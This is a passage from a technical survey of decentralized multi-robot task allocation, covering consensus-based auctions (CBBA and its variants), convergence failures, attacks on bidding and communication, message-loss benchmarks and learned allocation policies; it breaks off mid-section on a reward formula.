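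Choi and colleagues used this argument to prove that CBBA ends with the same allocation a central greedy planner would choose. In a fixed network with synchronized exchanges, CBBA needs at most $N_{\min}D$ rounds, where $N_{\min}$ is the number of tasks the team can assign and $D$ is the network's diameter, the number of hops between the two agents farthest apart. With ten assignable tasks and a diameter of 4, the limit is 40 rounds.

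The 50 percent guarantee then follows from comparing the greedy plan with the best one. The argument is simplest if bundles have no length limit. Whenever the greedy planner assigned a task, the agent that holds it in the best plan could also have bid on it. The winning bid was therefore at least what that agent would have gained from the task at that moment, and also at least what it would gain by adding the task to its final bundle. If every agent added its tasks from the best plan to its greedy bundle, the total value could at most double. These combined bundles would be worth at least as much as the best plan, so the greedy plan is worth at least half as much as the best plan.

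Both results depend on several assumptions.

| Assumption | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| The score has diminishing returns | The agents may never settle |
| Extra tasks never lower an agent's score | The agents may settle on less than half of the best score |
| The team's score is the sum of the agents' scores, and each depends only on that agent's tasks | An agent can't calculate its bids from its own bundle |
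| Scores stay the same during the negotiation | Bids that had settled can reopen |
| The network is fixed and connected, and exchanges are synchronized | The limit on rounds fails, and groups that lose contact can claim the same task |
| All agents break ties in the same way | Two agents with equal bids may both keep a task |
| Agents follow the rules and report accurate scores | The guarantee covers the reported scores, and the work may not get done |

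CBBA's agents agree on one owner per task by comparing bids, so they don't need the same information about the world, as robots that each run their own exact solver do. However, a bid based on bad information may give the task to the wrong robot.

Later algorithms relax some of the conditions. *Sample Greedy Based Task Allocation for Multiple Robot Systems* (2019) relaxes the second with a method whose guarantee also covers submodular scores that can fall when an agent adds a task. That guarantee holds in expectation, so a single run can do worse. *Distributed Task Allocation for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) proves a guarantee of at least one half for another distributed greedy method when the limits on the allocation form a matroid, a simple structure that includes a cap on the number of tasks per agent. The guarantee can be lower under more general limits.

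The guarantee also applies only to maximizing a score. Johnson and colleagues cite tests in which CBBA reached 93 percent of the best possible score, but it does worse when the goal is to minimize travel. Rodriguez, Koenig and colleagues (2026), in *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems*, compared CBBA with exact solutions in 4,000 random worlds with 5 to 20 robots, all in direct contact with each other. CBBA's median result was 81 to 84 percent of optimal, which means routes about 19 to 23 percent longer than necessary. Their own algorithm reached about 97 percent without needing more rounds. Its robots link neighboring targets into chains, bid on whole chains, and split chains or take them from each other. Every robot needs the same complete list of targets, because each works out the initial chains for itself.

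### Two agents that never agree

The convergence proof fails if one task can make another more valuable. Suppose agent 1 bids 10 on task A and then, with A in its bundle, 30 on task C. Agent 2 bids 10 on C first and then, with C in its bundle, 20 on A.

| Round | Agent 1's bids | Agent 2's bids | After they compare bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A for 10, then C for 30 | C for 10, then A for 20 | Agent 1 loses A and releases C; agent 2 loses C and releases A |
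| 2 | None | None | Both tasks are free again |
| 3 | A for 10, then C for 30 | C for 10, then A for 20 | The same as in round 1 |

Mirzaei and Esposito describe this kind of cycle, as does *Allowing Non-Submodular Score Functions in Distributed Task Allocation* (Johnson, Choi and colleagues, 2012). The two-round cycle assumes that neither agent will bid on its second task unless it holds its first. Cycles can still occur under other assumptions, but they take longer to repeat.

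Subtracting travel distance from a target's value can produce such bids. Suppose a corridor has robot 1 at 0 meters, target A at 10, target C at 11 and robot 2 at 21. Each target is worth 10.5 points, minus one point per meter traveled. Robot 1 bids 0.5 on A and then 9.5 on C, which is only 1 meter farther on. Robot 2 bids 0.5 on C and then 9.5 on A. Each robot is outbid on its first target and releases its second, which is 11 meters away and so not worth visiting alone. They then start again, although either robot could visit both targets for a total of 10 points.

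The robots could break this cycle by keeping their later tasks after losing an earlier one. Robot 1 would then travel 11 meters to C, and robot 2 would travel 11 meters to A. They would agree, but they would lose 22 points for travel and earn only 21.

Cycles are also hard to detect and interrupt. As the 2012 paper explains, a cycle can pass any number of tasks among any number of agents, and a team that escapes one can enter another later. In the paper's assessment, scores without diminishing returns very often cause cycling in practice.

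### A computer search for failures

Mirzaei and Esposito systematically checked which rules lead to such failures using Alloy, a language for describing a system in logic. Its analyzer turns the description into a formula of true-or-false variables and searches cases up to a size the user chooses for one that violates a stated property.

The case study was cloud computing, where companies' machines bid to host the parts of a virtual network, but the same auction rules apply to robots. One part of the model describes the machines, their capacities and links, and the items for sale. The other describes how each agent's bids, winners, timestamps and bundle change as it processes messages one at a time. The property checked was that all agents agree on every winner and winning bid once the number of messages reaches the network's diameter times the number of items, which should be enough for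 the highest bid on each item to cross the network.

They varied whether scores had diminishing returns and whether agents released the items that followed a lost one. The agents always agreed except when scores could rise and agents released later items, as in the example above. One sentence in a version of the paper attributes the failure to submodular scores, which have diminishing returns, but the worked explanation shows that the cause is scores without diminishing returns. Failing to agree within the message limit doesn't by itself prove that agents will never agree, but the two-agent cycle returns to exactly the same state, so it continues forever.

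The search was slow even for tiny teams. With three agents and two items, the first model produced about 259,000 logical clauses and took about a day to check on a 1.4 GHz computer. Mirzaei and Esposito then replaced Alloy's built-in integers and three-way relations with simpler structures, which cut the model to about 190,000 clauses and the checking time to under two hours. A counterexample with three agents is enough to show that a combination of rules is unsafe, but finding none is weaker evidence that it is safe, because a larger team could have a cycle that needs four agents.

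### Capping the bids

Johnson and colleagues' 2012 remedy lets agents keep their real scores but limits what they announce. An agent chooses tasks by the true marginal gain $c_{ij}$, where $i$ is the agent and $j$ the task. The bid it sends is

$$\bar{c}_{ij} = \min\Big(c_{ij},\ \min_{k \in b_i} \bar{c}_{ik}\Big)$$

where $b_i$ is its current bundle. No bid can therefore be higher than the ones before it. The agent considers only tasks that it can win with the capped bid, and among these it picks the one with the highest true gain.

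In the two-agent example, both agents now bid 10 on A and 10 on C. If the lower-numbered agent wins ties, agent 1 gets both tasks, which are worth 40 to it. In the corridor, robot 1 visits both targets and earns the 10 points.

Johnson and colleagues prove that for every capped bundle, some submodular score would have produced the same bids. Other agents see only the bids, so CBBA's convergence proof still applies. The 50 percent guarantee also holds for this substitute score, which is never written out, but it does not extend to the true score.

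The gap between the two scores can be large. Suppose C is worth 1,000 to agent 1 once it holds A, and a third agent bids 12 on C. Agent 1 can announce only 10, so the third agent wins C. If A is worth 10, the team gets 22 points when it could have had 1,010. The tie between agents 1 and 2 could also have lowered the team's score. With the opposite tie-breaking rule, agent 2 would have won both tasks for a total of 30, because capping the bids hid the fact that agent 1 could get 40.

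The method also requires an agent to calculate the same score whenever it is in the same situation. An agent that estimates travel times from random samples can do this by reusing its samples. If it draws new ones each time, the method is no longer guaranteed to converge.

The two older remedies performed worse. One measures every distance from the agent's starting position, which restores diminishing returns but ignores the travel saved by visiting neighboring targets together. The other, from the original CBBA paper, stops an agent from raising its bid on a task from one round to the next. In the two-agent cycle, both agents bid zero in round 2 and can never bid higher again, so the allocation stays free of conflicts but neither task gets done.

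In simulations with six agents and up to 50 tasks, capped bids scored well above the version that measures distances from the start, and about as high as a central greedy planner using the true score. The results were similar with 60 tasks, uncertain travel times and rewards that fell with delay. The cap therefore seems to lower the score little in ordinary routing problems, but Johnson and colleagues don't claim that it will always match the central planner.

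### Rebidding attacks

Capped bids stop honest agents from cycling, but they do not stop a malicious agent from preventing agreement. In Mirzaei and Esposito's model, an agent that has lost an item may not bid on it again. When they removed this rule, they used Alloy to find cases in which the agents failed to agree. They did this partly to check that the model worked, but the result also means that a malicious agent can block the auction by rebidding.

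This could happen under the rules for CBBA's asynchronous version in the 2011 paper by Johnson and colleagues. Suppose agent 2 has won task A with a bid of 20, and an attacker sends its own losing bid of 10 with a newer timestamp. A third agent accepts the lower bid because newer information may mean that agent 2 has withdrawn. When agent 2 receives the attacker's message, it resends its bid of 20 with a newer timestamp. The third agent switches back, and the attacker sends its bid of 10 again.

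Agent 2 never loses A in its own table, so the damage depends on what the others do. If the team waits for full agreement before it moves, it may never start. Otherwise, agent 2 can do the task. But if the third agent can do A for a score of 15, it may claim A each time it believes the best bid is 10, then lose it again to agent 2 and release every task it added in the meantime.

Agents could stop the simple attack above by signing their messages and keeping a history of bids. Signatures stop an attacker from bidding in another agent's name, and the history lets neighbors recognize and ignore an agent that bids again on a task it has lost.

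Honest agents sometimes have good reason to rebid, though. If the winner of a task releases it, the runner-up should be able to take it. In the two-agent cycle, both honest agents do this in round 3, and a strict history check would flag them both. A fairer check would have to use messages that may arrive late or out of order to establish whether the previous winner had already withdrawn. CBBA's agents also keep their bundles private, so a neighbor can't verify that an agent released a task because it lost an earlier one. An attacker could win a task with a high bid, pretend to have lost an earlier one, release the task and repeat the process.

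Signing bids doesn't stop an attacker from sending different bids to different neighbors. Two neighbors can prove the contradiction by comparing the signed bids, but only if they can communicate without going through the attacker. Agreement among agents that may lie in this way requires stronger protocols than max-consensus.

### One high bid that breaks no rule

An attacker can do harm even when the team reaches agreement. Suppose four robots share twenty tasks, and each robot can hold five. One compromised robot bids 1,000 on each of five tasks that are worth about 10 to the others. It signs its bids and never repeats one on a task it has lost. The five bids are equal, so they are consistent with diminishing returns. The team agrees quickly, and every task has exactly one owner, but the compromised robot holds a quarter of the tasks and won't do them.

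This attack would pass Mirzaei and Esposito's check, which tests only whether agents agree on the winners and the bids. The limit of five tasks would reduce the damage if the other robots enforced it. They could also reject any bid higher than an honest robot could make, but the attacker can win by bidding only slightly more than its real competitors.

Guillet, Grand and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Consensus-based Task Allocation Algorithms with Bid Intercession to Foster Mixed-Initiative*, use the same effect for a good purpose by letting a human operator replace a robot's bid. In their example, a ground robot bids 10 to deliver medical supplies after an earthquake, and two drones bid 8 and 6. The operator knows that the building is unstable and the ground robot is too heavy, and so raises the lower drone bid from 6 to 11. That drone then wins the task through the usual exchange of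 bids.

Guillet and colleagues tested the idea in 880 simulated runs with four robots and 50 tasks, some of which led to a follow-up job that needed a particular skill. The simulated operator knew in advance which follow-up jobs would appear and raised the bids of robots that could do them. When the operator did this for every task, the total delay on follow-up jobs fell by at least two-thirds in every scenario. But in the most uneven scenario, where one robot had to do most of the work, the total delay over all tasks was 17 percent lower without any intervention. Agents can therefore agree as usual and still get a worse result, even when the person changing the bids is well informed and means well.

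The operator's power also makes the operator's account a new target for attackers. Robots have a lower priority than the operator and can't override the operator's bids, so the operator's last bid stays in force if they lose contact. Someone who took over the account could send one set of false bids that would remain in force after the attacker disconnected. Guillet and colleagues didn't test communication failures and leave them to later work.

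### Agreement without a common clock

Standard CBBA assumes that agents exchange bids in synchronized rounds. On real radios, short rounds leave out slow agents, while long rounds make everyone wait. If each agent waits to hear from all the others, one broken link can stop the team. Johnson and colleagues' asynchronous version lets each agent build its bundle and process messages at its own pace. It timestamps each winning bid. For each combination of sender and receiver beliefs, it specifies whether the receiver should accept the message, keep its own entry or clear it, and whether to pass anything on.

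This version still converges when the tasks don't change. In a test with 8 agents and 35 tasks, the agents sent 956 messages, most of them in the first tenth of a second, and then stopped. When a new task appeared every 0.2 seconds, each one caused a burst of about 50 messages that ended before the next task appeared. When a new task appeared every 0.05 seconds, the agents were almost always still negotiating, so a team that waited for everyone to agree might never begin.

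Johnson and colleagues therefore let each agent decide for itself that its bundle is final once it has received nothing that affects its table for longer than a set time. In their tests, the right waiting time hardly depended on the number of agents or tasks, so a team could measure it in advance, though they note that it may differ under other communication conditions. An agent whose radio link has failed also receives nothing, so it could wrongly assume its bundle is final and start on a task that a teammate has already won.

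A recent variant, described in *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation*, reduces the traffic itself. Agents negotiate when something important happens, such as a robot finishing a task, failing at one or finding a new one, or after a set interval if nothing has happened. They shorten this interval when there are many conflicts over tasks. In simulation, the method completed about as many tasks as methods that communicate constantly, often with around a tenth of the network traffic. The shorter interval helps a team recover from a real change, but a rebidding attacker could create conflicts to make the other agents communicate more often and use up the bandwidth that the method is meant to save.

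## Lost and delayed messages

An agent that hears nothing for a while can't tell whether its teammates have nothing to report or their messages failed to arrive. Every decentralized allocator needs a rule for this situation, and the rule determines what kind of mistake a lost message causes.

### What one lost message can do

Suppose the auctioneer is itself a robot that can do tasks, as in Otte, Kuhlman and Sofge's *Auctions for multi-robot task allocation in communication limited environments* (2020). It sends the winner an award and does the task itself if it receives no acknowledgment. This rule works well if the award is lost, but if the award arrives and the acknowledgment is lost, both robots do the task.

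An auctioneer that assumed every award had arrived would avoid this duplication, but a lost award would then leave the task undone. Adding more acknowledgments doesn't solve the problem, because the last message in any exchange may also be lost. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem. A designer can make one of the two mistakes rarer, but this usually makes the other more common. Photographing a roof twice only uses some extra battery, while delivering a second medical kit to the same address may leave someone else without one.

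A lost message can also leave a stale claim. Suppose robot 2 wins a task with a bid of 20 and later releases it, but robot 3 doesn't receive the release. Robot 3 could do the task for a score of 15, but its table still shows a bid of 20, so it doesn't bid. Johnson and colleagues' rules for ACBBA, the asynchronous version of CBBA, can correct this. If robot 3 sends a message listing robot 2 as the winner, robot 2 replies with an empty bid and the current time. But agents send only new or relevant information to save bandwidth, so robot 3 may not mention the task.

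Delay can do the same damage, since a message that misses its bidding round has no effect until the next one. A robot may also receive an old claim to a task after the message releasing that task, and it can use timestamps to detect this only if the team's clocks roughly agree.

### When the network splits and rejoins

Suppose four robots have agreed to visit two targets each when a hill blocks communication between two pairs of them. If both pairs keep to the agreement, they duplicate no visits, but neither pair takes over for a robot that has crashed in the other. If each pair assumes that the other is gone, it divides all eight targets between its own two robots, and the team may visit every target twice.

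When contact returns, the pairs can compare bids to decide who visits the remaining targets. They also have to exchange lists of finished targets, or a robot may win one that the other pair has already visited. And they need new bids, because the robots have moved since calculating the old ones.

*Decentralized Task Allocation Using Local Information Consistency Assumptions* (Johnson, Choi and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of allocator. The first needs the whole team to agree on some information. In the second, which includes CBBA, each agent acts on its own best estimate. When the network splits, the first kind often loses its guarantees. The team can wait for the network to reconnect, which may never happen, or continue with the agents still in reach and hope that later changes don't spoil the result. The second kind keeps working during a split, but more than one agent may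 claim the same task.

CBBA can converge even if some links work only part of the time. *CC-OPI* (2026), a study of drone swarms with limited communication, notes that CBBA's convergence theory covers changing networks if the links that exist at different moments within a period together connect the team. A drone that flies back and forth between two groups can therefore provide enough communication, as long as the tasks and scores don't change faster than it can carry updates.

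The robots in *CoCoPlan* (2026) are designed for gaps in communication. They work apart and reconnect occasionally to share information and plan. In a hardware test in a 138-by-114-meter office area, they completed 11 tasks in 537 seconds with only five communication events.

Other planners try to prevent the split. The planner in *Failure-Resilient Multi-Robot Coordination with $k$-Connectivity Constrained Submodular Maximization* (2026) requires a network that stays connected after the loss of any $\beta$ robots. For $\beta = 1$, a ring of robots meets this requirement, but a line does not, because losing a robot in the middle cuts it in two. The requirement conflicts with covering more ground, because robots must stay closer together to keep spare links. A high-flying relay drone can ease this conflict, but the review *A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms* (2026)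 warns that the failure of a relay can itself partition a swarm.

### Three models of a lossy channel

Simulations of message loss mostly use three models, and the same average loss can have very different effects under each.

In the Bernoulli model, each message is lost independently with the same probability $p$. At 25 percent loss, if a robot sends a message three times, the chance that all three copies are lost is only 1.6 percent.

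The Gilbert–Elliott model produces bursts of loss. Each link switches between a good state and a bad state, and in the simplest version the good state delivers everything and the bad state nothing. Lott and Honary, whose benchmark uses all three models, set the probabilities of staying in the good state ($p_{GG}$) and in the bad state ($p_{BB}$) from one message to the next as

$$p_{GG} = 1-(1-\rho)\,p, \qquad p_{BB} = \rho + (1-\rho)\,p$$

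where $p$ is the long-run share of lost messages and $\rho = 0.8$ is the correlation between one state and the next. At 25 percent loss, a link in the bad state has an 85 percent chance of staying there. The chance of losing three messages in a row is then $0.25 \times 0.85^2$, or 18 percent, more than eleven times as high as under the Bernoulli model. Quick repeats therefore help much less when losses come in bursts.

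In the Rayleigh fading model, loss depends on distance and on random reflections of the signal. A message arrives if the received power is at least as high as the receiver's threshold. In decibel units, Lott and Honary calculate the received power as

$$P_{\text{rx}} = 30 - \big(40 + 30\log_{10} d\big) + 10\log_{10} h$$

where $d$ is the distance in meters and $h$ is a random fading factor that averages 1. With a threshold of −50.66, which they use in one of their tests, a robot misses about 2 percent of messages from a teammate 6 meters away, 14 percent from 12 meters and 39 percent from 18 meters. The robots at the two ends of a team therefore have the most trouble coordinating.

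### Six allocators in the same simulated world

Lott and Honary's benchmark, published in September 2026, compares two bidding methods, CBAA and ACBBA, with four others.

| Allocator | What each robot plans | What it sends for the allocation |
|---|---|---|
| CBAA | Its next target | Bids and winners |
| ACBBA | A bundle of targets | Bids, winners and timestamps |
| PI | A route of several targets | What each target adds to its route |
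| HIPC | Routes for itself and for teammates it can predict | Its own route |
| DMCHBA | An assignment for the whole team | Nothing |
| DGA | Many complete team plans | Routes that have changed |

Performance Impact (PI) resembles CBBA, but a robot that loses a target drops only that target and recalculates the rest of its route. In Hybrid Information and Plan Consensus (HIPC), each robot makes a greedy plan for itself and the teammates whose behavior it can predict, and keeps only its own part of that plan. It then compares its predictions with the routes its teammates announce.

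The Distributed Matching-by-Clone Hungarian-Based Algorithm (DMCHBA) makes enough virtual copies of each robot to cover all the targets, adds dummy tasks if the numbers don't match, and solves the resulting one-to-one assignment exactly. Each robot then visits the targets assigned to its copies. The Decentralized Genetic Algorithm (DGA) keeps 30 complete team plans on each robot, and combines and mutates them for 25 generations whenever the robot needs to replan. Robots share changed routes, so a good route found by one robot can improve the plans on another.

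Lott and Honary simulated four robots that started along one edge of an empty 19-by-19 grid and took about 1.6 seconds to move one cell. All four had the positions of the ten randomly placed targets. Three of the six allocators used the same settings for MinMax and MinSum, and the other three had separate settings for each objective, which made nine configurations. Each configuration was run on 500 layouts under 25 channel conditions: perfect delivery, and eight levels of each of the three loss models, with nominal loss rates from 5 to 70 percent. This made 12,500 runs per configuration and 112,500 in all.

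Loss affected both the allocators' messages and the robots' position reports. A robot removed a target from its list only after visiting it or receiving a report that placed a teammate there, so a lost report couldn't cause the team to skip a target. These runs therefore mostly measure wasted travel and provide little evidence about missions in which a lost message leaves work undone.

| Allocator | Longest route (steps) | Total travel (steps) | Messages per team step |
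|---|---|---|---|
| DGA | 24.49 | 67.22 | 3.38 |
| DMCHBA | 24.78 | 89.99 | 2.08 |
| HIPC | 25.12 | 66.95 | 2.61 |
| CBAA | 26.02 | 96.42 | 5.19 |
| ACBBA | 26.91 | 95.73 | 3.71 |
| PI | 29.05 | 105.92 | 2.48 |

The table gives averages over the 24 lossy conditions. Figures for the longest route and message count come from runs with MinMax settings, and those for total travel come from runs with MinSum settings. The longest route was shortest with DGA in 18 of the 24 conditions, but DGA's average lead over DMCHBA was only 0.29 steps, or about half a second of driving. Under perfect delivery, DGA needed 9.6 seconds of processor time per mission, against 0.025 seconds for DMCHBA, and the simulated clock didn't include this time. On a real team, DGA's lead could disappear unless the robots can compute while they drive.

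PI's results show that a test with perfect message delivery can be misleading. PI came third for total travel under perfect delivery, with 62.5 steps, but last in the lossy conditions, where its total rose by 69 percent and DGA's by 25 percent. Under MinSum settings, PI's robots averaged 3.4 repeat visits per mission, compared with 1.3 for HIPC and 1.2 for DGA. Repeat visits don't explain the whole ranking, though. Under MinMax settings, DMCHBA made more of them than HIPC (1.7 against 1.4), but its longest route was still shorter because it spread the work more evenly.

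Lott and Honary count a message sent to all three teammates as one message, whatever its length, so a complete route counts the same as a single bid. DMCHBA's low count is still informative because its robots send only the general traffic common to every allocator in the benchmark.

### Whether the robots agree before they start

In a second test, the robots stood still and tried to agree on a complete plan. Lott and Honary left out CBAA, which plans only one target at a time, and ran the other five algorithms on 100 layouts with ten targets. They counted how many plans were viable, meaning that every target had exactly one robot, and how many of those were also stable.

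| Allocator | Perfect delivery: viable / stable | 50% loss: viable / stable | Longest route under perfect delivery (median steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPC | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 40 |
| DMCHBA | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 22.5 |
| ACBBA | 100 / 98 | 35 / 9 | 40 |
| PI | 97 / 70 | 18 / 3 | 48 |
| DGA | 100 / 100 | 5 / 4 | 21 |

Message losses were independent (Bernoulli). HIPC was completely reliable, but on the 68 layouts where all five allocators reached a stable plan, its longest route was almost twice as long as DMCHBA's.

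ACBBA and PI often reached a viable plan and then lost it. One likely reason is that their robots announce only changes instead of resending their whole tables. At 50 percent loss, an announcement has a one-in-eight chance of reaching all three teammates directly. Other robots may pass it on, but those messages can be lost too.

DGA usually failed at lower loss rates. In this test its robots sent complete plans in fragments, and a receiver needed every fragment before it could use a plan. At 50 percent loss, a four-fragment plan sent once would arrive complete one time in sixteen. DGA did even worse on larger problems. With 25 or 50 targets, it reached no viable plan at 25 percent loss, whereas HIPC and DMCHBA succeeded every time.

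DGA did badly here but well in the moving test because a moving robot doesn't need a complete plan that everyone shares. It follows at most the next three targets of its own best plan, and it can repair that plan as it goes. ACBBA likewise agreed on a stable plan in only 9 of 100 attempts at 50 percent loss, yet its longest route in the moving test was on average just 10 percent longer than DGA's. Prior agreement matters much more for tasks that a team mustn't do twice, or that robots can't hand over once they have set out.

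### Allocation by shared prediction

DMCHBA's perfect score in the static test does not show that it can cope with lost messages, because it sent none and loss applied only to the allocators' own messages. All four robots had the same list of targets and starting positions and ran the same deterministic calculation, so they got the same answer regardless of message loss.

HIPC did send messages, but it probably succeeded for much the same reason. With identical inputs, each robot could predict its teammates' routes correctly, and the messages only confirmed what it had already calculated. ACBBA's robots also had identical inputs, but each planned only for itself and relied on messages to detect conflicts.

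This approach is called implicit coordination, and *Decentralized Task Assignment for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Alighanbari and How, 2005) studies its weakness. Implicit coordination depends strongly on all vehicles having the same information, and getting them to agree on that information can take a long time. In the earlier example of two robots running the same exact solver, a single lost position message put both on task A and left task B undone.

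Alighanbari and How add a second planning step in which the vehicles share their plans as well as their data, which reduced conflicts in their simulations. HIPC, a related method described in *The hybrid information and plan consensus algorithm with imperfect situational awareness* (Johnson, Choi and How, 2014), lets each agent track wrong predictions and drop those that hinder agreement. In the two-robot example, robot 2's announced claim to A would contradict robot 1's prediction that robot 2 would do B. Robot 1 could then stop planning for robot 2 and treat its claim like any other bid. This correction needs a message, so a team whose inputs differ depends on the radio again.

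Lott and Honary's moving test gives some idea of how message loss affects DMCHBA, because in that test its robots could miss reports of each other's positions. As independent loss rose from zero to 40 percent, the longest route grew by 13 percent under DMCHBA and 11 percent under DGA, so DMCHBA was no more resistant to loss than DGA. Even this test was fairly easy, because every robot knew all ten targets from the start, no new ones appeared, and messages that arrived took about 0.04 seconds, a small fraction of the time needed to move one cell.

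The simulation also exempted one kind of message from loss. Before each move, a robot announced the cell it was about to enter, and these collision-avoidance messages always arrived after the usual short delay. The allocators couldn't use them as information about teammates. But on a real team, the same interference would probably block these messages too, and the robots would have to slow down, keep farther apart or rely on their own sensors to avoid crashing. The benchmark therefore leaves out some of the harm a bad channel would do.

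### What earlier comparisons found

Otte and colleagues compared six kinds of auction in simulation and on real quadrotors, with communication ranging from perfect to none. Many of the auctions performed about equally well with perfect communication but degraded in different ways as it worsened, so the best choice depended on the channel. Repeating the names of earlier winners in later rounds was an easy way to improve multi-round auctions, since it corrects the stale information that a single lost message can leave.

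Nayak, Yeotikar and colleagues (2020) made the first systematic comparison of more than two decentralized allocators in *Experimental Comparison of Decentralized Task Allocation Algorithms Under Imperfect Communication*. They tested five algorithms on 50 random problems per condition: CBAA, ACBBA, PI, HIPC and DHBA, a forerunner of DMCHBA that assigns one target per robot. When the targets were known and communication was good, the longest route of any robot was generally shortest under ACBBA. When the robots first had to search for the targets and communication was poor, the simpler CBAA was usually the better choice.

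ACBBA's fall to fifth place in 2026 doesn't contradict this result, because DGA and DMCHBA weren't in the earlier test and the two simulators call the allocators in different ways. Tuning may also matter. Nayak and colleagues chose their settings under perfect communication and let ACBBA's robots plan up to 25 known targets ahead, while Lott and Honary limited them to two. In a companion study, *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications* (2026), Lott and Honary found that 25 percent loss changes which bundle lengths give ACBBA and PI the least total travel. Settings tuned in a laboratory with a good radio may therefore be wrong for the field.

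*Comparison of Distributed Task Allocation Algorithms Considering Non-Ideal Communication Factors* (Cao, Long and colleagues, 2025) disagrees more sharply, finding CBBA the most reliable of six allocators at agreeing on a plan before the mission. It tested the synchronized version, whose agents exchange tables in every round, so a later exchange can make up for a lost one. That may explain why CBBA did better there than ACBBA did in the 2026 study, though neither study compares the two versions directly.

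Cao and colleagues also found that bit errors, which damage a message without stopping it, cause conflicting allocations. When a bid is lost, the table keeps its old number, but a damaged bid can replace that number with a wrong one. A checksum lets the receiver detect and discard most damaged messages, which then have the same effect as lost ones.

All these allocators rely on at least some messages arriving. *Development of Decentralized Task Allocation Algorithms for Multi-Agent Systems*, a University of Maryland thesis, considers teams in which the chance of a message getting through at any moment is far below 1 percent. It proposes two "playbook" algorithms for this case, one based on dividing up the area and the other on a traveling salesperson's route.

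### Jammers that choose what to block

In a channel model, messages are lost regardless of what they contain, and a jammer may also block them regardless of content. *A Survey of UAV Communication Networks* (2026) distinguishes constant jamming, in which the attacker transmits all the time, from reactive jamming, in which it transmits only after detecting a signal. If a robot sends a message five times over a channel with 50 percent independent loss, the chance that every copy is lost is about 3 percent, but a reactive jammer within range can try to block all five.

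The average loss rate is a poor measure of an attack because the harm depends on which messages are lost. In Lott and Honary's lossy runs, a DMCHBA team sent very roughly 190 messages per mission. Suppose ten of these were position reports, each showing a robot at a different target it had just visited. A jammer that blocked only those ten would cause about 5 percent loss, the mildest level in the benchmark. Yet no robot would learn that a teammate had visited a target, and each would keep every target on its list until it had visited that target itself. Encryption would hide the contents of the reports, but an attacker who could see a robot hovering over a target might still guess when to jam.

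A jammer can also target the link whose loss does the most harm. If four robots form a chain, blocking the middle link in both directions splits the team into two pairs, even though the other two links still work. *Anti-Jamming based on Null-Steering Antennas and Intelligent UAV Swarm Behavior* (2025) warns that one disrupted link can cascade into a loss of communication across the network.

One response is to plan for the worst case. *Robust Multi-Robot Active Target Tracking Against Sensing and Communication Attacks* (2021) assumes that an attacker can disable up to a known number of sensors and communication links, and will choose the most harmful ones. Its algorithm converts the communication attacks into a roughly equivalent number of sensor attacks and plans against the total. The algorithm worked in simulation, but it needs to know how many links an opponent can block, and an operator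 in the field seldom has that information.

Other researchers try to keep the links open. *Anti-Jamming based on Beam-Steering Antennas and Intelligent UAV Swarm Behavior* (2025) uses a genetic algorithm to choose the drones' positions and beam directions together, with the aim of maximizing the swarm's communication capacity. Capacity is only an indirect measure of success in task allocation, since a formation that improves communication may take the drones away from their targets.

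A team can also coordinate without messages, which the 2026 review of mixed swarms describes as immune to jamming but less efficient. The immunity covers only the coordination itself, so a jammer can still prevent the rest of the team from learning that a task has appeared after launch or that a robot has crashed.

The same review cites a study in which policies trained under simulated jamming had a 40 percent higher mission success rate than traditional protocols. This relative gain could mean that success rose from 50 to 70 percent of missions, or from 10 to 14 percent. It also depends on whether the real jammer behaves like the one in training.

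## Allocation policies learned from data

Auctions and consensus methods score tasks with a formula that a person wrote, such as added route length or reward minus distance. A learned allocator gets its decision rule from thousands of simulated missions. A training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a neural network to make choices that led to good missions more likely. The trained network, called a policy, chooses a task based on the agent's current observations. It can reflect patterns that nobody put into a formula, such as how much bad weather slows travel, but there is no proof of how well it will perform on missions unlike those in training.

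### What goes into a learned allocator

An agent observes itself, its teammates and the open tasks. The number of teammates and tasks varies, so a network with a fixed number of inputs is unsuitable. A graph network treats each agent and task as a node, and updates each node with an average of information from the nodes linked to it, however many there are. An attention network uses a weighted average instead, and calculates the weights from the observations, so a nearby task can count for more than a distant one.

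*Communication-Aware Heterogeneous Graph Learning for Decentralized Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents CommHG, a graph-based allocator for robots that human operators can assist remotely. Each robot builds its own graph from what it has sensed or received, and the graph records how old each report is and which reports are missing. In a test with 8 robots and 56 tasks, Yuan and colleagues shortened the radio range and set a 30 percent chance that communication would fail or be delayed. CommHG's results barely changed, but a version whose graph ignored which reports had arrived fell about 22 percentage points behind CommHG in the share of mission value completed on time.

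All agents usually receive the same reward, which measures how well the whole team did. CommHG's reward adds up the value of completed tasks, with a discount for lateness, and subtracts small penalties for waiting tasks and conflicting choices. A shared reward gives no agent a reason to hoard tasks, but it makes learning harder because a good result may be due to a teammate's choice.

Many systems therefore train with more information than the robots will have later. A second network, the critic, receives the full state of the simulation, including messages still in transit, and estimates how well the rest of the mission will go. The training algorithm compares the actual outcome with this estimate. After training, the robots no longer need the critic, and each runs the policy on its own observations. This method, called centralized training with decentralized execution, requires a simulator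 because the critic needs complete information, which is unavailable in the field.

### From a boat's observations to its next task

*Reinforcement Learning Based Heterogeneous Task Allocation Under Spatio-Temporal Environmental Uncertainty* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a task allocator for uncrewed boats in stormy water. Storms slow the boats and their work, and also block messages. The boats have no map of the storms. Some tasks need one boat with a particular sensor, some need several boats at once, and some involve carrying a load between places.

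When a boat is free, it chooses its next task in four steps:

1. It collects its own state, the states of teammates whose messages got through, and the open tasks. These data include each task's position, the capabilities it still lacks, and travel times estimated for calm water.
2. An encoder turns the data into features $F$ and multiplies each by a gate between 0 and 1, giving $F \odot \sigma(WF+b)$. The weights $W$ and $b$ come from training, which can therefore reduce the influence of unreliable estimates.
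3. One attention layer combines the boat's features with those of its teammates, and a second combines the result with the features of the tasks.
4. The network scores every task and converts the scores into probabilities. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become 67, 24 and 9 percent.

In training, the boat picks a task at random with these probabilities so that the algorithm can try alternatives. In the tests, it always takes the most probable task.

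The reward comes only at the end of a mission. In simplified notation, it is

$$R = -t - r_\alpha\sum_{j\ \text{finished}} w_j - r_\beta\, n_{\text{unfinished}}$$

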